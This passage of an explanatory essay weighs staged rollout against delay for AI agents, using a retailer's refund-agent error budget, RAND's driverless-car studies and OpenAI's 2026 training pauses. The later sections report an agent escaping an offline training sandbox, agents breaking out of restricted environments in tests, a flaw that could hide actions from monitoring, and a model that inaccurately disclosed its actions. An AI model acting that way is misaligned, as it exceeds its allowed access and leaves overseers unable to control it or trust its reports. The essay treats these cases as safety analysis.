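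A simplified version for the retailer might have a budget of $20,000, which is ten severe errors, and five stages of one week. Assume, as in Littlewood and Strigini's formula, that the retailer starts with no useful belief about the error rate. After *n* clean requests, the probability of ten or more severe errors in the next *m* requests is

[*m* / (*n* + *m*)]¹⁰

This stays within 1% as long as *m* is no more than about 1.72 times *n*. The retailer has 3,000 clean cases from shadow mode but counts them as only 300, since shadow mode can't show how customers react to the agent. If no severe errors occur, the rollout goes like this:

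| Week | Clean requests counted so far | Requests the rule allows | Share of the week's 14,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 516 | 4% |
| 2 | 816 | About 1,400 | 10% |
| 3 | About 2,200 | About 3,800 | 27% |
| 4 | About 6,000 | About 10,400 | 50% (the maximum) |
| 5 | About 13,000 | About 22,400 | 50% (the maximum) |

If the agent made three severe errors in the second week, the retailer would have only seven left in its budget and would raise its estimate of the error rate. The rule would then allow about 940 requests in the third week, so the share would fall to 7% instead of rising to 27%.

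Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases for each of five kinds of data. In four of them, about 1.2% of releases used up the budget, compared with a tolerance of 5%, so the method was more cautious than necessary. In the fifth, the new version became more harmful at every stage, and the method failed because it sized each stage using results from earlier, less harmful ones. A refund agent could have the same problem if fraudsters learn its weaknesses as it handles more requests.

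They also applied the method to a six-stage release at LinkedIn, simulating individual users from group averages. The schedule LinkedIn's staff had chosen without a budget roughly matched one the method produced when it saved part of the budget for later stages. A team could similarly work out how much loss its usual schedule implies and decide whether that much is acceptable.

The retailer would also need to know about most of a week's errors before it sizes the next stage. If customers take 30 days to report a wrong payment, weekly stages are too short. The payment software would still need its caps, so that no single error can cost more than the budget.

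### The case for an early limited release

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), the company releases its systems, learns from how people use them and adjusts its safety measures. It believes AI advances continuously instead of in one sudden leap. If that is right, mistakes with today's systems help prepare for more powerful ones.

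Some faults appear only in use. Uber learned about its login problem from customers who could not sign in, and OpenAI's long-running model got around restrictions in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. Running the same tests for longer would probably not have revealed either fault.

Waiting can also lead to deaths if the existing system is dangerous. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND, compares allowing driverless cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

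In one scenario from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, they save 580,000. Early release saves more lives because the cars improve sooner by driving more miles, and people start replacing their old cars sooner.

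Kalra and Groves compared launching self-driving cars early with waiting, across 500 scenarios. Launching early saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios, and waiting never saved more in the long term. The two policies were about equal only if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

Their result depends on the cars being safer than people from the first day. Kalra acknowledged that nobody had an accepted way to tell when a car had reached that level. She also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cost the most lives of all, and suggested that the right time was probably somewhere between the two policies. (Kalra's husband was a co-founder of the driverless-vehicle company Nuro. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the work.)

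For the retailer, the comparable condition is an error rate below break-even. An agent with a higher error rate loses money from the start and will improve only if the retailer turns its mistakes into new tests, instructions or limits. Below break-even, a limited release saves money and produces evidence the retailer can't get any other way.

### The case for going slower

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and took part in the GPT-2 release, said that publishing the model in steps was already iterative deployment. He was objecting to how OpenAI described that release. The company had called its caution excessive and attributed it to a belief that AI would arrive in one leap, but Brundage said this belief had played no role.

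His main concern was the burden of proof. Nolan reports that he thought OpenAI was moving towards requiring "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern, and would otherwise keep releasing. LinkedIn's software applies a rule like this when it recommends widening a rollout after a week of inconclusive data. That is reasonable for a new page layout, which LinkedIn can switch off, but much harder to justify when the missing evidence concerns irreversible harm.

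Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, argued that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers have fixed it. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Limiting an agent to a small share of requests reduces the number of people harmed, but not how badly each of them is harmed. If the refund agent handles only 1% of requests and reveals a woman's new address to a violent former partner, she is in as much danger as she would be after a full launch.

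Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each one changes little, but that a new AI system may differ greatly from the last. The retailer's rule of returning to shadow mode after a model change rests on the same reasoning.

Competition makes it harder to hold a gate. The retailer can calculate that it forgoes up to $5,940 for each day it stays at 1%, but it can't identify an error that another week of testing prevented. Managers therefore see the cost of waiting more clearly than the benefit. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on long-term risks, said when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's leaders urged AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive,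 Sam Altman, backed the idea. A shared slowdown would help because a company that waits alone may lose customers to its rivals. Within a company, it helps if the person who decides on each gate isn't paid according to the launch date.

The case for early release is strong for a refund agent with a $50 cap, a hold on payments and a measured error rate below break-even, but weak for an agent whose first serious mistake could be irreversible, particularly if the people it might harm never agreed to take part. OpenAI and its critics disagree mostly about the second kind of agent, where nobody can yet measure the probability of the worst outcome.

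### What stopping involves

OpenAI has provided several recent examples of stopping. Two of them interrupted training, and one cancelled a release.

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the breach of Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework.

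During the pause, staff made the security changes described earlier and extended the monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and first used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. Constellation Research says the new monitoring checks a model's output at every token, the small unit of text it produces at each step.

In a second incident on September 20, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

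Most of that detection lag came after the alert. If the refund agent ran continuously at full volume, it would handle about 21 requests in the first 15 minutes and another 208 before it stopped. Better monitoring could prevent at most the first 21, and only a faster response could prevent the rest.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and any use of tools by its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on October 1.

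Outsiders have not confirmed all of the repairs. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by October 22. A company that plans a pause should decide in advance who will check the repairs, because the team that wants to resume has a reason to find them sufficient.

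OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting its own work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

The new model was better at persisting with difficult tasks, but Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions. The Free Press Journal reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations but doesn't name them, so outsiders can't judge how far it fell short or how strict the release criteria were.

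OpenAI's customers could keep using earlier models, which made the cancellation much less disruptive. The retailer is in a similar position while its staff still handle most requests. If it suspects a serious fault at this stage, withdrawing the agent's authority costs little more than delaying the next increase. Staying at 10% for two extra weeks forgoes up to $75,600 in savings. Returning to shadow mode for those two weeks forgoes $84,000 and prevents the agent from making any further payments.
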